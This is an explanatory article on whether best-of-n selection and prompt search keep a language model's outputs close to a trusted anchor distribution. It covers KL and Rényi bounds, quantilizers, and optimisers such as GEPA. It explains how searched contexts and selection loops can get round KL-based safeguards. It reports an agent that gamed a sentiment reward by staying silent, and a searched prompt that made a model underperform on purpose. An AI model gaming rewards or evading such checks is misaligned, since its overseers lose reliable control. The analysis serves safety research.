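# Does searching over prompts free a language model from its typical behaviour?

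## Why would a language model's outputs stay close to its typical behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The model's context is all the text it has before it starts a reply, which can include instructions, worked examples, notes from earlier sessions and its own earlier outputs. A prompt is a context that a person wrote, or a program found by searching, as a single piece.

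Developers usually draw several replies from a model and keep the one with the best score, or they train the model until high-scoring replies become common. Safety researchers have long worried about this because a score hardly ever captures everything its designer cares about, so the highest-scoring reply may be one that nobody wanted. A common reassurance is that selection works only on what the model already produces, so harmful replies that are rare before selection stay rare after it. We call this the anchoring argument. The anchor is the distribution that the selected replies are supposed to stay close to. The core of the argument has a one-line proof, but the proof assumes a fixed context, and developers now search over contexts as well.

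### Probabilities, scores and nats

Given a context x, a language model assigns a probability p(y|x) to each complete output y. These probabilities form a conditional distribution, and each context has its own. Sampling means drawing an output at random from that distribution. A score is a number r(x, y) that a program or person assigns to the result.

Suppose a firm has a model write reminders about unpaid invoices. Under the firm's ordinary prompt (the reference context, x0), the model writes a courteous reminder 90% of the time, a blunt one 9% of the time and a threatening one 1% of the time. The firm scores reminders by how fast customers pay, and threatening reminders score highest, followed by blunt ones. The firm then uses best-of-n with n = 10, drawing ten drafts for each reminder and sending the one with the highest score. It sends a courteous reminder only if all ten drafts are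 courteous, which happens with probability 0.9^10, or about 34.9%. It sends a threatening one if at least one draft is threatening, which happens about 9.6% of the time. It sends a blunt one the remaining 55.6% of the time, approximately.

How far has the firm moved from the model's ordinary behaviour? The usual measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a new distribution q and a reference p it is

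KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y|x) · log [ q(y|x) / p(y|x) ],

which is the logarithm of "how many times likelier than before", averaged over what the new procedure actually outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in probability. In the invoice example the three terms are −0.33 for the courteous reminders, 1.01 for the blunt ones and 0.22 for the threats, so the firm has moved 0.90 nats. The measure has no term for whether the move was a good one.

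### What selection can and cannot do

The cleanest version of the guarantee comes from the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in 2015. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility, then picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), suggests weighting the actions in the trusted distribution by how likely a human is to perform them.

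A quantilizer discards every action below the cut and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states this as a lemma. The limit also holds for any set of actions, because it holds for each one. The same limit applies to expected harm, for any measure of harm that is never negative, even if the designers don't know in advance what the harm looks like. MIRI reports from Taylor's paper that keeping the top 10% multiplies expected harm by at most 10, and keeping the top 1% multiplies it by at most 100. No strategy that respects such a limit has higher expected utility than the quantilizer.

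Carey distinguishes limiting the probability of harm from the stronger guarantee of good results. The quantilizer's true performance has a guaranteed minimum only if the demonstrations were decent and the proxy score (the measurable stand-in for what the designer wants) never understates true performance by more than a fixed amount. In three small control and video-game tasks, his quantilizers all did better on the true objective than agents trained to maximise the proxy. They did clearly better than plain imitation of the demonstrations in one task, with q = 0.01, but somewhat worse in the other two.

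How to train a quantilizer is still an open problem, according to a reply in a comment thread on the newsletter of the research group Forethought. The practical substitute is best-of-n, which generates n drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. The winning draft can be a threat only if at least one of the n drafts is a threat, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance for a single draft. This bound holds for any score, even one that is careless or designed by an enemy.

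*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) gives a formula for how best-of-n sampling changes the probability of each output, assuming that no two outputs share a score and no single output has much of the probability. An output's new probability density is its old density times n·Q^(n−1), where Q is the share of ordinary outputs that score no higher. Q is at most 1, so the multiplier is at most n. Averaging the logarithm of the multiplier over the selected outputs gives the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one, log n − (n−1)/n.

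Many papers treated that expression as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound on the true drift and can be much too high. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selecting the best of n draws can at most produce the better output every time, a drift of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is very improbable, as with long texts, and n is not too large.

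The table below gives the ceilings for an event with probability one in a billion under the reference context. The last column is the highest possible win rate, which is how often the selected output scores better than a single ordinary draw. Beirami and colleagues show that this rate cannot exceed n/(n+1).

| Draws (n) | Ceiling for a one-in-a-billion event | Ceiling on KL, in nats | Ceiling on win rate |
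|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | 1.4 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 3.6 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 5.9 | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a thousand | 12.8 | 99.9999% |

Selecting the best of a thousand draws can beat the ordinary output nearly every time, but it raises the chance of a one-in-a-billion event to one in a million at most. Raising that chance to 50% by selection alone would take at least half a billion draws for a single reply. Gui and colleagues computed the highest win rate that any method could reach for a given KL divergence from the original model, and best-of-n falls short of it by less than one percentage point.

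Two cautions apply to these numbers. First, Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people query models billions of times a day, so even very rare behaviours will occur. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-billion behaviour would occur about once a day, and a one-in-a-million behaviour about a thousand times. Second, the factor n applies to only one selection. An agent that chooses the better of two drafts at each of twenty steps can make a particular sequence of steps up to 2 to the twentieth power, or about a million, times as likely. MIRI notes that Taylor's own analysis found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

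### The argument as applied to language models

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning changes the model. The model produces outputs, each output is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring outputs more probable. To limit how far the model drifts, developers have often subtracted from the score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the model in training and the model they started from, the "base policy". Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) state the anchoring argument for this method in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They write that when very bad outcomes are unlikely under the base policy, "this method ensures they remain very unlikely."

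A KL penalty gives a somewhat weaker guarantee than this suggests, because KL divergence is an average and can stay small despite one large exception. If a model gives its ordinary reply about 69% of the time and, the other 31% of the time, a disastrous reply that originally had a probability of one in a billion, its KL divergence from the original model is about 5.8 nats. That is below the best-of-1,000 ceiling of 5.9 nats. A KL limit set at that ceiling would therefore, on its own, allow the disastrous reply almost a third of the time, whereas picking one of a thousand samples from the original model would produce it at most once in a million times. The anchoring argument is strongest, and most worth testing, for selection from actual samples, where the limit applies to each event separately.

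Its first premise is that the anchor can be trusted. The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, which applies Taylor's idea to language models, defines the base distribution as a set of outputs "we think are 'normal' or 'unlikely to lead to doom'". The goal is to sample from it many times without ever getting a bad output. Cohen and colleagues require less of their trusted policy, only that it can be "trusted to avoid the particular bad outcomes" at issue.

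The paper states the argument in order to attack this premise. A language model trained on human text imitates people, and an imitation that is close in the usual sense can still do things those people would never do. If the imitator gives a tiny probability to an action the humans never take, the divergence of the humans from the imitator can be tiny, but the divergence of the imitator from the humans is infinite. An agent can therefore stay very close to its base policy and be infinitely far from the people whose behaviour justified the trust. The paper also proves that the problem is worst in novel situations. An ideal Bayesian imitator that meets an unprecedented event cannot rule out that its demonstrators would now do something simple and strange, and maximising a reward is simple. The KL budget an agent needs to exploit this depends on how briefly the event and the reward can be described,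 not on how safe the demonstrators were. The theorem concerns an idealised predictor. An experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, found a milder version of the effect, which the paper calls bad but not catastrophic.

For the systems of 2025 and 2026, the link to human text is even looser. The RLHF Book, a textbook on training models with human feedback, describes today's post-training (all training after a model has learned to predict text) as a process of many stages. According to its *Lecture 10*, developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to a reference model to speed up learning. Regularisation has since returned with tool-using models, but it now limits drift from the distribution that generated the training samples. Lambert, lecturing in the same course, calls reinforcement learning "a very strong optimizer" and rejects the idea that post-training only adds a cosmetic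 layer. The anchor for a current model is therefore the trained policy, whatever training made typical for it. The arithmetic of selection is the same for this anchor as for any other, but the grounds for trusting it are different. The fact that people seldom write something is no longer much evidence that a model will seldom write it, so somebody has to measure what the trained model does.

The guarantee has a drawback even when the anchor is sound, because the factor n limits every rare event, including welcome ones. If a correct proof of a hard theorem has probability one in a billion under the ordinary prompt, a thousand draws have at most a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model exactly to the extent that it is more powerful. A commenter on the post thought this trade-off mattered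 less than whether the training distribution was safe. Either way, anyone who wants rare and excellent outputs has a reason to look for a more effective method than drawing more samples, and the obvious one is to change the prompt.

This argument assumes that x is the same on both sides of every formula above, though people who use it seldom say so. The n drafts all come from p(y|x0), and the bound compares the winner with that same distribution. The bound doesn't limit how much p(y|x) may differ from p(y|x0) when x is a different text, so it doesn't apply when a developer also chooses x. How rare an output is depends on the context. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) therefore assigns each query its own probability of eliciting a given behaviour. With enough samples, even jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) that seem to fail turn out to have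 a probability above zero, and the risk in deployment often comes from the few queries whose probability is highest.

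## Does the bound still hold when the context is chosen too?

Suppose the firm from the invoice example rewrites its prompt instead of drawing more drafts. It tries a few hundred versions and keeps the one whose reminders bring in money fastest, which tells the model to write like an impatient debt collector. Under this searched context, x*, the model writes a threatening reminder 30% of the time, compared with 1% under the old prompt, x0. The firm still draws ten drafts and sends the one with the highest score. At least one of the ten is a threat with probability 1 − 0.7^10, so about 97% of the reminders sent are now threats.

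The tenfold limit on best-of-ten still holds relative to the new prompt, because 97% is 3.2 times 30%. But threats are 97 times as likely as under the old prompt. Wahi (2026) makes the same point in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* about pipelines that first optimise a prompt and then select among its outputs. The prompt can make an exploit more common and selection can then amplify it, so a safeguard that covers only the selection step may miss the prompt's effect.

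### Why the two steps do not add up

Measuring the two steps separately and adding them does not repair the bound, because the sum can be smaller than the true drift. If we count only whether a reminder is a threat, changing the prompt from x0 to x* adds 0.78 nats and selecting the best of ten under x* adds another 1.05, for a total of 1.83 nats. The true drift of the sent reminders from the model's behaviour under x0 is 4.35 nats, more than twice as much.

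To see where the missing nats come from, write q for the distribution of the reminders the firm sends, p* for the model's distribution under x*, and p0 for its distribution under x0. Then

KL(q‖p0) = KL(q‖p*) + Σ q(y) · log [ p*(y) / p0(y) ].

The last term has the same logarithms as KL(p*‖p0), the KL divergence of the new prompt from the old one, but weights them differently. The KL divergence averages over what the new prompt ordinarily produces, so threats, which became 30 times as likely, get a weight of 0.30. Selection raises that weight to 0.97. A prompt can look close to the original on average because its worst outputs are still uncommon, but selection makes those outputs common.

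KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the divergence from A to C can exceed the divergence from A to B plus the divergence from B to C. Cohen and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which an agent's divergence from its base policy stays small while its divergence from the people that policy imitates is infinite.

Weaker rules do hold. KL divergence belongs to a family called the Rényi divergences, which have an adjustable "order". As *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) sets out, order 1 is KL divergence itself, order infinity is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, and the value never falls as the order rises. The family as a whole fails the triangle inequality too, but *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) proves a weak version that ties different orders together. Its special case for KL, a corollary in *Shifted Composition III* (2024),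 works out as

KL(q‖p0) ≤ 2 · KL(q‖p*) + R2(p*‖p0),

where R2, the divergence of order 2, is log Σ p*(y)²/p0(y). For the invoice firm R2 is 2.25 nats, and the right-hand side comes to 4.35, almost exactly the true drift.

Worst-case factors are simpler still, because they multiply. *Simulation of Random Variables under Rényi Divergence Measures of All Orders* (2018) gives the formal version, which is that the largest absolute difference in log-probability between two distributions is a true distance. If x* makes no output more than 30 times as likely as x0 does, and selection multiplies any output's probability by at most 10, then no output becomes more than 300 times as likely as it was under x0.

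All these rules need a limit on how much more likely x* makes the outputs that matter, and a free choice of prompt comes with no such limit. A maximum context length doesn't help much because, as Wahi points out, it makes the number of possible prompts finite but puts no useful number on the drift they can cause. A one-line instruction can change behaviour a great deal, and a long addition may hardly change it.

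### An anchor that covers contexts as well

The anchoring argument can be rebuilt if the anchor includes the contexts. Let μ(x) be the probability that a context drawn at random from ordinary use is x, where ordinary use means whatever people and ordinary software would supply. Draw a context from μ, then an output from the model under that context. The probability of the pair is

P(x, y) = μ(x) · p(y|x),

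and the overall probability of an event A, such as a threatening letter, is the average of p(A|x) over natural contexts. We'll call P the joint anchor, and p(·|x0), the model's behaviour under the ordinary prompt for one task, the task anchor.

Averaging a bound over prompts does not make it account for the choice of prompts. Beirami and colleagues, for example, extend their best-of-n bound to any distribution of prompts, but they use the same distribution before and after selection. Their average therefore measures how far selection moves the outputs for each prompt, and leaves out the effect of replacing the prompts themselves.

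Researchers can estimate some features of the joint anchor. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* starts from a distribution of queries, which serves as μ. The method takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a sample of queries, puts them on a doubly logarithmic scale, fits a straight line through them and extends it to larger numbers of queries. For misuse, the researchers had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances. When they predicted the most dangerous of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

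That is good evidence that rare failures can be predictable, within limits. The queries came from a fixed generator and nobody adapted them to the model's answers, so the forecasts cover the worst query that many users would hit by chance. Someone deliberately searching for a bad query could find a worse one. The paper also warns that an evaluation set may be too small to show the extreme tail. If a context appears once in a hundred million queries, and the sample contains no similar but slightly milder contexts, the ten highest scores would show no sign of it.

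### Sampled contexts and constructed contexts

How much protection the joint anchor gives depends on how the developer came by the context.

Suppose first that a developer samples m contexts from μ, draws n outputs from each, and keeps the best of the mn pairs. Each pair on its own is a draw from P. The selected pair can be in A only if at least one of the mn pairs is, and by the union bound (the chance that any of several things happens is at most the sum of their chances) this has probability at most mn · P(A). Outputs from the same context are related, but the union bound doesn't require independence. So the earlier guarantee still holds with mn in place of n, and the KL divergence from P is at most log(mn).

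The same bound applies if the developer tries out the m contexts, picks one, and then draws n fresh outputs from it. Any given context is at most m times as likely to be picked as it is to come up in a single draw from μ, and choosing among the n outputs adds a factor of at most n.

Now take a developer who constructs x* directly, by whatever method, and always uses it. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the drift of a pair into the drift of the context plus the average drift of the output once the context is fixed. The new procedure puts all its probability on x*, so the first part is log(1/μ(x*)). The second part is the best-of-n drift under x*. Together,

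KL ≤ −log μ(x*) + log n.

A matching bound holds for single events. Because P(A) includes the contribution of x*, it is at least μ(x*) · p(A|x*), so p(A|x*) is at most P(A)/μ(x*). Selection multiplies that by at most n. Together, a constructed context and selection can therefore make A at most n/μ(x*) times as likely as it is across natural contexts.

An example shows how much these cases differ. Suppose event A has probability 10^−12 under the ordinary prompt x0 but probability 1/2 under an unusual context, x*, which occurs once in a hundred million natural contexts, so μ(x*) = 10^−8. If x* accounts for nearly all of A's overall probability, then P(A) is about 5 × 10^−9.

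| Procedure | Probability of A | Drift from the anchor, in nats | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 outputs under x0 | at most 10^−9 | at most 5.9 | task anchor |
| Best of a million natural contexts, one output each | about 0.005 | at most 12.8 | joint anchor |
| One output under x* | 0.5 | 18.4 | joint anchor |

The last row involves no selection among outputs. To make A as common by selecting under x0, the developer would need at least 500 billion draws per reply. Sampling natural contexts is much more effective, but the developer would still need about 140 million of them to produce A half the time.

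An optimiser that uses the scores of earlier prompts to write the next ones may need far fewer trials than sampling from μ. Its later prompts are no longer draws from μ, so the number of trials does not limit how much it can raise A. If it reaches x* after 2,000 trials, it has still raised A from 5 × 10^−9 to 0.5, a factor of a hundred million. The argument "we only tried 2,000 prompts" is therefore valid only if the prompts came from natural use and the scores did not influence which prompts were tried.

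The 0.005 in the middle row is an average over many developers who each sample a million contexts. About 1 in 100 of them will have x* among their million, and if its score is the best, that developer may adopt it for everything. Half of that developer's replies will then be A, while the other 99 developers will see almost none. Wahi similarly observes that a bad instruction in a prompt people keep and reuse can affect a whole class of later answers, whereas a bad selection spoils only one. An average of 0.5% is therefore little reassurance about a harm that is serious only when it happens in bulk.

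### When the ceiling stops meaning anything

In the example, x* had a probability of one in a hundred million, which is high for an exact piece of text. Suppose instead that a search returns 20 tokens of gibberish, and that natural use would produce each token with probability 1/50,000, about the same as a random pick from a typical vocabulary. The context's negative log-probability is then 20 × log 50,000, or 216 nats, which puts the ceiling on amplification at about 10^94. An event with a natural probability of one in 10^90 could happen every time without violating the bound.

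Far fewer than 20 tokens are enough for the bound to allow a rare event to become certain. Two random tokens have a probability of 4 × 10^−10, so the bound allows them to raise an event's probability by a factor of up to 2.5 billion, which is enough to make a one-in-a-billion event certain.

Even when the upper bound is high, most strings of random tokens presumably leave the event about as rare as before. An empty bound puts no useful limit on p(A|x*), so somebody has to measure it.

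The formula also works poorly for sensible prompts, because it counts the improbability of the exact wording. If each token of a competent 400-token instruction has a surprisal of two nats given the tokens before it, the whole instruction has a surprisal of 800 nats, far more than the gibberish. The instruction is clearly not the stranger of the two texts, so the measure should reflect how common this kind of context is.

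It is fairer to group contexts together. Let S be a set of contexts, such as all instructions to write like an impatient debt collector, and suppose the developer uses a random member of S, drawn in proportion to μ. By the same derivation, the choice of context contributes −log μ(S) nats, and the ceiling is n/μ(S). If one natural context in 10,000 belongs to S, that contribution is 9.2 nats, however long the individual texts are. The 10^−8 in the worked example is best read as the share of natural use that belongs to a whole family of contexts with the same effect.

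This version covers a random member of S, but a search returns a particular one. If one member in a million has a much stronger effect than its neighbours, an optimiser may well find it, and a developer who reports the figure for the whole family will have undercounted by up to 13.8 nats. The developer also has to fix S before looking at the result, because any text belongs to some large, reasonable-looking family that could be picked afterwards.

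### Rounds of selection

A developer can also change the context without editing the prompt. If software adds each round's winning output to the context for the next round, as many agents do with their notes and drafts, selection in one round determines the model's input in the next.

If the loop runs for R rounds and keeps the best of n outputs each time, the factors multiply, as in the earlier case of twenty choices between two drafts. A whole sequence of outputs can then become up to n^R times as likely as it is in the same loop without selection. By the chain rule, the KL divergence is at most R times the single-round ceiling. Ten rounds of best-of-100 allow up to 36 nats and a factor of 10^20, while a single best-of-1,000, which also uses a thousand draws, allows up to 5.9 nats and a factor of 1,000.

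Beirami and colleagues prove a version of this for a method that builds one reply in blocks of tokens, drawing n candidates for each block and keeping the best. The bound grows in proportion to the number of blocks. They also report that block-by-block selection can generally reach a similar balance of reward and drift with n about ten times smaller. This makes the method attractive, but it also makes the number of candidates per step a poor measure of how hard a system has optimised.

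The factor n^R is an upper limit, and loops often gain less than it allows. Suppose a result takes ten steps, and the model takes each step with probability 1/100 once the earlier ones are in place. Without selection, the full sequence has probability 10^−20. The table compares ways of allocating the draws.

| Method | Total draws | Probability of all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| One best-of-1,000 over complete sequences | 1,000 sequences | about 10^−17 |
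| Ten rounds of best-of-100, score recognises each step | 1,000 steps | about 1% |
| Ten rounds of best-of-500, score recognises each step | 5,000 steps | about 94% |
| Ten rounds of best-of-100, score recognises only the finished result | 1,000 steps | about 6 × 10^−19 |

When the score reflects each step, a few thousand draws routinely produce a result that would never occur by chance. When the score depends only on the finished result, the first nine rounds choose among drafts more or less at random, and the loop does worse than selecting among complete sequences. Beirami and colleagues repeat the same requirement from earlier work on block-by-block selection, that the method is meaningful only if the score of an unfinished reply reflects how well the reply will turn out.

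The gain from selection compounds across rounds only if the earlier winners also make A more likely later. If A is a single reply in the last round, and nothing in the earlier rounds changes its probability from 10^−12, then ten rounds of best-of-100 still leave it at 10^−10 or less, however unusual the earlier outputs are. The gain does compound when each winner makes the model more likely to go further in the same direction, as a half-finished proof or a plan it has started to carry out can.

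An experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows how little KL divergence the later steps can require. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation, while Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines and also served as the agent's base policy. A sentiment classifier rewarded the agent for cheerful replies from the student, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. When the budget was 20 nats, the agent used much of it in the first few turns by having the teacher write nothing. After that the transcript was full of empty turns and Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget.

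When the conversation was longer but the limit on total drift stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent for a 10-nat agent and more frequent for a 20-nat agent, even though the drift per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should count total drift, not drift per token. GPT-3.5-turbo, as judge, preferred the untrained base model's teacher to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons. The agent's behaviour came from training rather than selection, but in both cases an early, large departure from typical behaviour changes the context so that later odd behaviour becomes typical.

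The factor n^R compares the loop with the same loop without selection, and that unselected loop may itself be unsafe. A model that reads ten rounds of its own output may drift far from how it behaves in a single reply, even if the software always keeps the first draft. Tests of single replies under x0 therefore don't establish how the unselected loop behaves.

### Which anchor does a safety argument need?

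The case for the task anchor starts from the fact that the firm's reminders go to its customers, which makes what a novelist might ask the same model to write irrelevant. Threatening letters are fairly typical of a model when people ask it for thriller dialogue. If a search found the words "write this as a scene from a thriller", the context would be natural and so would the output given that context. The joint anchor would therefore measure little drift, even though the firm would be sending threats to people who owe it money. The joint anchor covers contexts and outputs, but not whether the context is true of the situation in which someone uses the output.

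The task anchor is also the one developers usually have evidence about, since they test a product with its actual prompt. But it treats every change as drift, good or bad. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests getting more ability out of a model by asking for the work of an unusually capable person, a change intended to leave the old distribution. Anyone who insists on the task anchor must either forbid such prompts or count a large number of nats against a harmless improvement. The choice of x0 is also somewhat arbitrary, since two employees would write it differently and their versions could give quite different probabilities for a rare event.

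The joint anchor doesn't depend on one person's wording, and it allows for the prompts people ordinarily write. Wide use also provides evidence about P, as when a model has answered billions of queries with very few disasters. A developer who samples a thousand natural contexts and picks the best can reasonably rely on that evidence, provided they allow for the selection making disasters up to a thousand times as likely.

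It can't support trust in any particular context. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, explains the appeal of quantilizers with a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. Choosing at random is very likely safe, even if nobody can vouch for any single apple. The essay also asks how anyone would estimate the expected error or decide on an acceptable level of risk. This is harder for the joint anchor, because μ changes whenever people find new uses for a model. The larger difficulty is that a search doesn't choose at random. In the worked example, A has a natural probability of only 5 × 10^−9, but nearly all of that probability sits in one context, which corresponds to the rotten apple. If the score happens to favour A, the search selects for that context.

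So the two anchors support different claims. A claim that a product will behave well at its task needs the task anchor, and evidence gathered under x0 no longer supports that claim once the developer switches to x*. The developer can instead test under x*, which makes p(·|x*) the new anchor, and best-of-n then raises the measured rate of any behaviour by at most a factor of n. But to show with 95% confidence that A happens less than once in a million replies, a tester needs about three million replies with no instance of A, and must repeat the test after every change of prompt.

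A claim about what a search might find, made before anyone has tested the result, must use the joint anchor. The claim is strong if the search only samples natural contexts and picks among them. If the search writes its own contexts, the ceiling is n/μ(x*), which is too large to rule anything out for most texts an optimiser might return.

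## How are prompts and contexts searched for?

According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), every prompt search needs a set of contexts to try, a way to score them and a rule for stopping. Methods differ mainly in how they produce the next candidate. Some generate each one independently, while others use the results of earlier trials, which can range from just a score to a full record of what went wrong. Experiments from 2026 give conflicting results on how complex a search needs to be.

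### Language models that write prompts

Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), from 2022, is best-of-n applied to prompts. A language model reads a few examples of a task with their correct answers and writes an instruction that could have produced those answers. Software collects many instructions, tests each on labelled examples and keeps the highest-scoring one. The result is an ordinary written instruction. APE also had an optional loop that kept searching from the first candidates, but Chen (2026) notes in *Simplicity Goes Far* that the loop stopped helping within a few rounds and was off by default.

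OPRO (2023) adds a history of earlier instructions and their scores to the search. *CRCL at SemEval-2024 Task 2* (2024) describes how a team used this method in a language-understanding competition. The team put the history and some sample problems into a model's context, and the model wrote a new instruction. Software tested the new instruction and added it to the list if it beat the lowest score there. The team ran this loop ten times. The context showed the model which instructions scored better, but included no explanation of why.

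*Local Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes ProTeGi, in which a model's wrong predictions are used to produce written criticisms that guide the next edit. Its inventors called these criticisms "textual gradients", although the method involves no calculus. EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder keep a population of prompts and use a language model to alter them. *PMPO* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that Promptbreeder also evolves its own methods of alteration. MIPROv2 searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples. According to *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026), it uses Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for deciding which combination to test next. All of these methods return text that a person can read.

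### GEPA

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) has become the standard comparison for newer prompt optimisers. Its user supplies a system with one or more prompts, a set of training tasks, a score and a budget of rollouts. A rollout is one run of the system on one task, including the scoring. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, give the algorithm, which in outline is:

1. Software splits the training tasks into a feedback set and a validation set, and scores the starting prompt on the validation set.
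2. It picks a prompt from a pool of candidates, which at first holds only the starting prompt.
3. It runs the system with that prompt on a few feedback tasks and records the reasoning, tool calls, error messages and scores.
4. A language model reads the prompt and these records, diagnoses what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
5. Software runs the revised prompt on the same few tasks. If the score has not improved, it discards the revision. Otherwise it scores the revision on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.
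6. The loop returns to step 2 until the budget runs out. The search returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

For the invoice firm, the records might show that customers ignored reminders with no due date, and the reviser would add a rule about due dates. They might also show that the customers who paid within a day had all received threats.

In step 2, GEPA keeps the prompts that hold the top score on at least one validation task and drops any that another prompt dominates. It then picks one of the rest at random to revise, favouring those that lead on more tasks. It does this because a search that always revises the best prompt so far tends to get stuck. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, this rule gained 12.4 percentage points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

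Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. HotpotQA and HoVer require facts from several documents, IFBench tests exact instruction-following, PUPA concerns privacy, and the last two benchmarks test mathematics. The scores are percentages for Qwen3 8B.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO (24,000 rollouts) | GEPA | GEPA's rollout budget |
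|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

Reinforcement learning clearly outperformed GEPA on AIME-2025, a set of competition problems. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation, which only helps to choose among prompts. It needed between 79 and 737 training rollouts to reach its best prompt, and on one task it matched GRPO's best validation score after six.

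The prompts GEPA returns are readable and often long. On HotpotQA, where the system searches for documents twice, GEPA expanded the one-line prompt for the second search into about a page of advice. The new prompt explains that the first search usually covers one entity and that the second should look for the connected document still missing. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a gain of 5.6 points on the MATH-500 problems after 445 evaluations, and traces it largely to more mundane rules about answer format, which turned near-misses into exact matches.

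The algorithm works just as well when the score rewards failure. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score and searched for an instruction that would make GPT-5 Mini do badly while still describing the task correctly. The instruction they found cut the model's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%.

### How much of this machinery is necessary?

Chen tested a much simpler search on the same six benchmarks. For each candidate, a language model reads a few randomly chosen training examples and writes a prompt from scratch, without revising an earlier one. Software then keeps the best candidate. With GPT-4.1-mini, this control averaged 61.14%, the same as GEPA, and used 55% fewer rollouts. GEPA led by 6 points on HotpotQA and by 4.7 on LiveBench-Math, while the control led on IFBench, PUPA and HoVer, though on HoVer it needed slightly more rollouts than GEPA. These results are mostly from single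 runs, so they don't establish a ranking.

Chen's budget formula implies that the HotpotQA search tried only 20 candidate prompts, yet accuracy rose from 36.1% to 59.0%. Choosing the best of 20 accounts for at most 3.0 nats of drift from the prompts the proposer model writes after reading training examples with their answers. Those prompts may already be far from anything people would ordinarily supply, so most of the distance from ordinary prompts may come from how the proposer works rather than from selection.

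*Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026) keeps GEPA's feedback but drops its pool of prompts. After each set of runs, a "teacher" model reads the results and revises a single prompt. Chang and Chen report results comparable to GEPA's or better with fewer rollouts, and a lead that grows as the teacher gets stronger. Reinforcement learning still did better on some interactive games. If the teacher's effect holds up, prompt search will become more powerful with each generation of models, even without a better algorithm.

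A search can also work without labelled answers. In *PrefPO*, the user provides a starting prompt and criteria in plain language. One language model selects which of two outputs better meets the criteria and gives reasons, and another revises the prompt. PrefPO matched or beat GEPA and other leading methods on six of nine reasoning tasks.

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, asked why prompt search works on some tasks and fails on others. Suppose a search tries N prompts on one question, drawing M responses from each, and prompt n gives the right answer with probability p_n. The measured scores vary across prompts, and the expected variance is

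((N−1)/N²) · Σ p_n(1−p_n)/M + (1/N) · Σ (p_n − p̄)²,

where p̄ is the average of the p_n. The first term is luck in the sampled responses, which shrinks as M grows. The second is the real difference between prompts, and it is the only part a search can learn from. On IFBench the real differences are larger than the luck, but on AIME the luck is larger. More training questions can make matters worse, because different questions favour different prompts and the preferences cancel out in the average.

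Gao and colleagues looked for the few questions on which prompts' results differed most, then used reinforcement learning on only those questions to train a model to write system prompts. Training on two questions from AIME 2024 raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 47.0% to 54.0%, while training on all thirty gave 47.2% and GEPA gave 46.9%. On IFBench, training on a small subset did worst, reaching at most 37.4%, compared with 39.5% for training on all 64 examples and 39.1% for GEPA.

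Training on two questions did not always work this well in the AIME experiment. Another highly ranked pair reached only 50.1%, and the best gain was 1.4 points when a smaller model answered the questions. The search also took a lot of compute, since the analysis of AIME 2024 alone sampled 128 responses to each of 30 questions under each of 16 prompts, about 61,000 in all. The experiment does show that a small training set doesn't imply a weak search, because two well-chosen questions moved the model further than thirty did.

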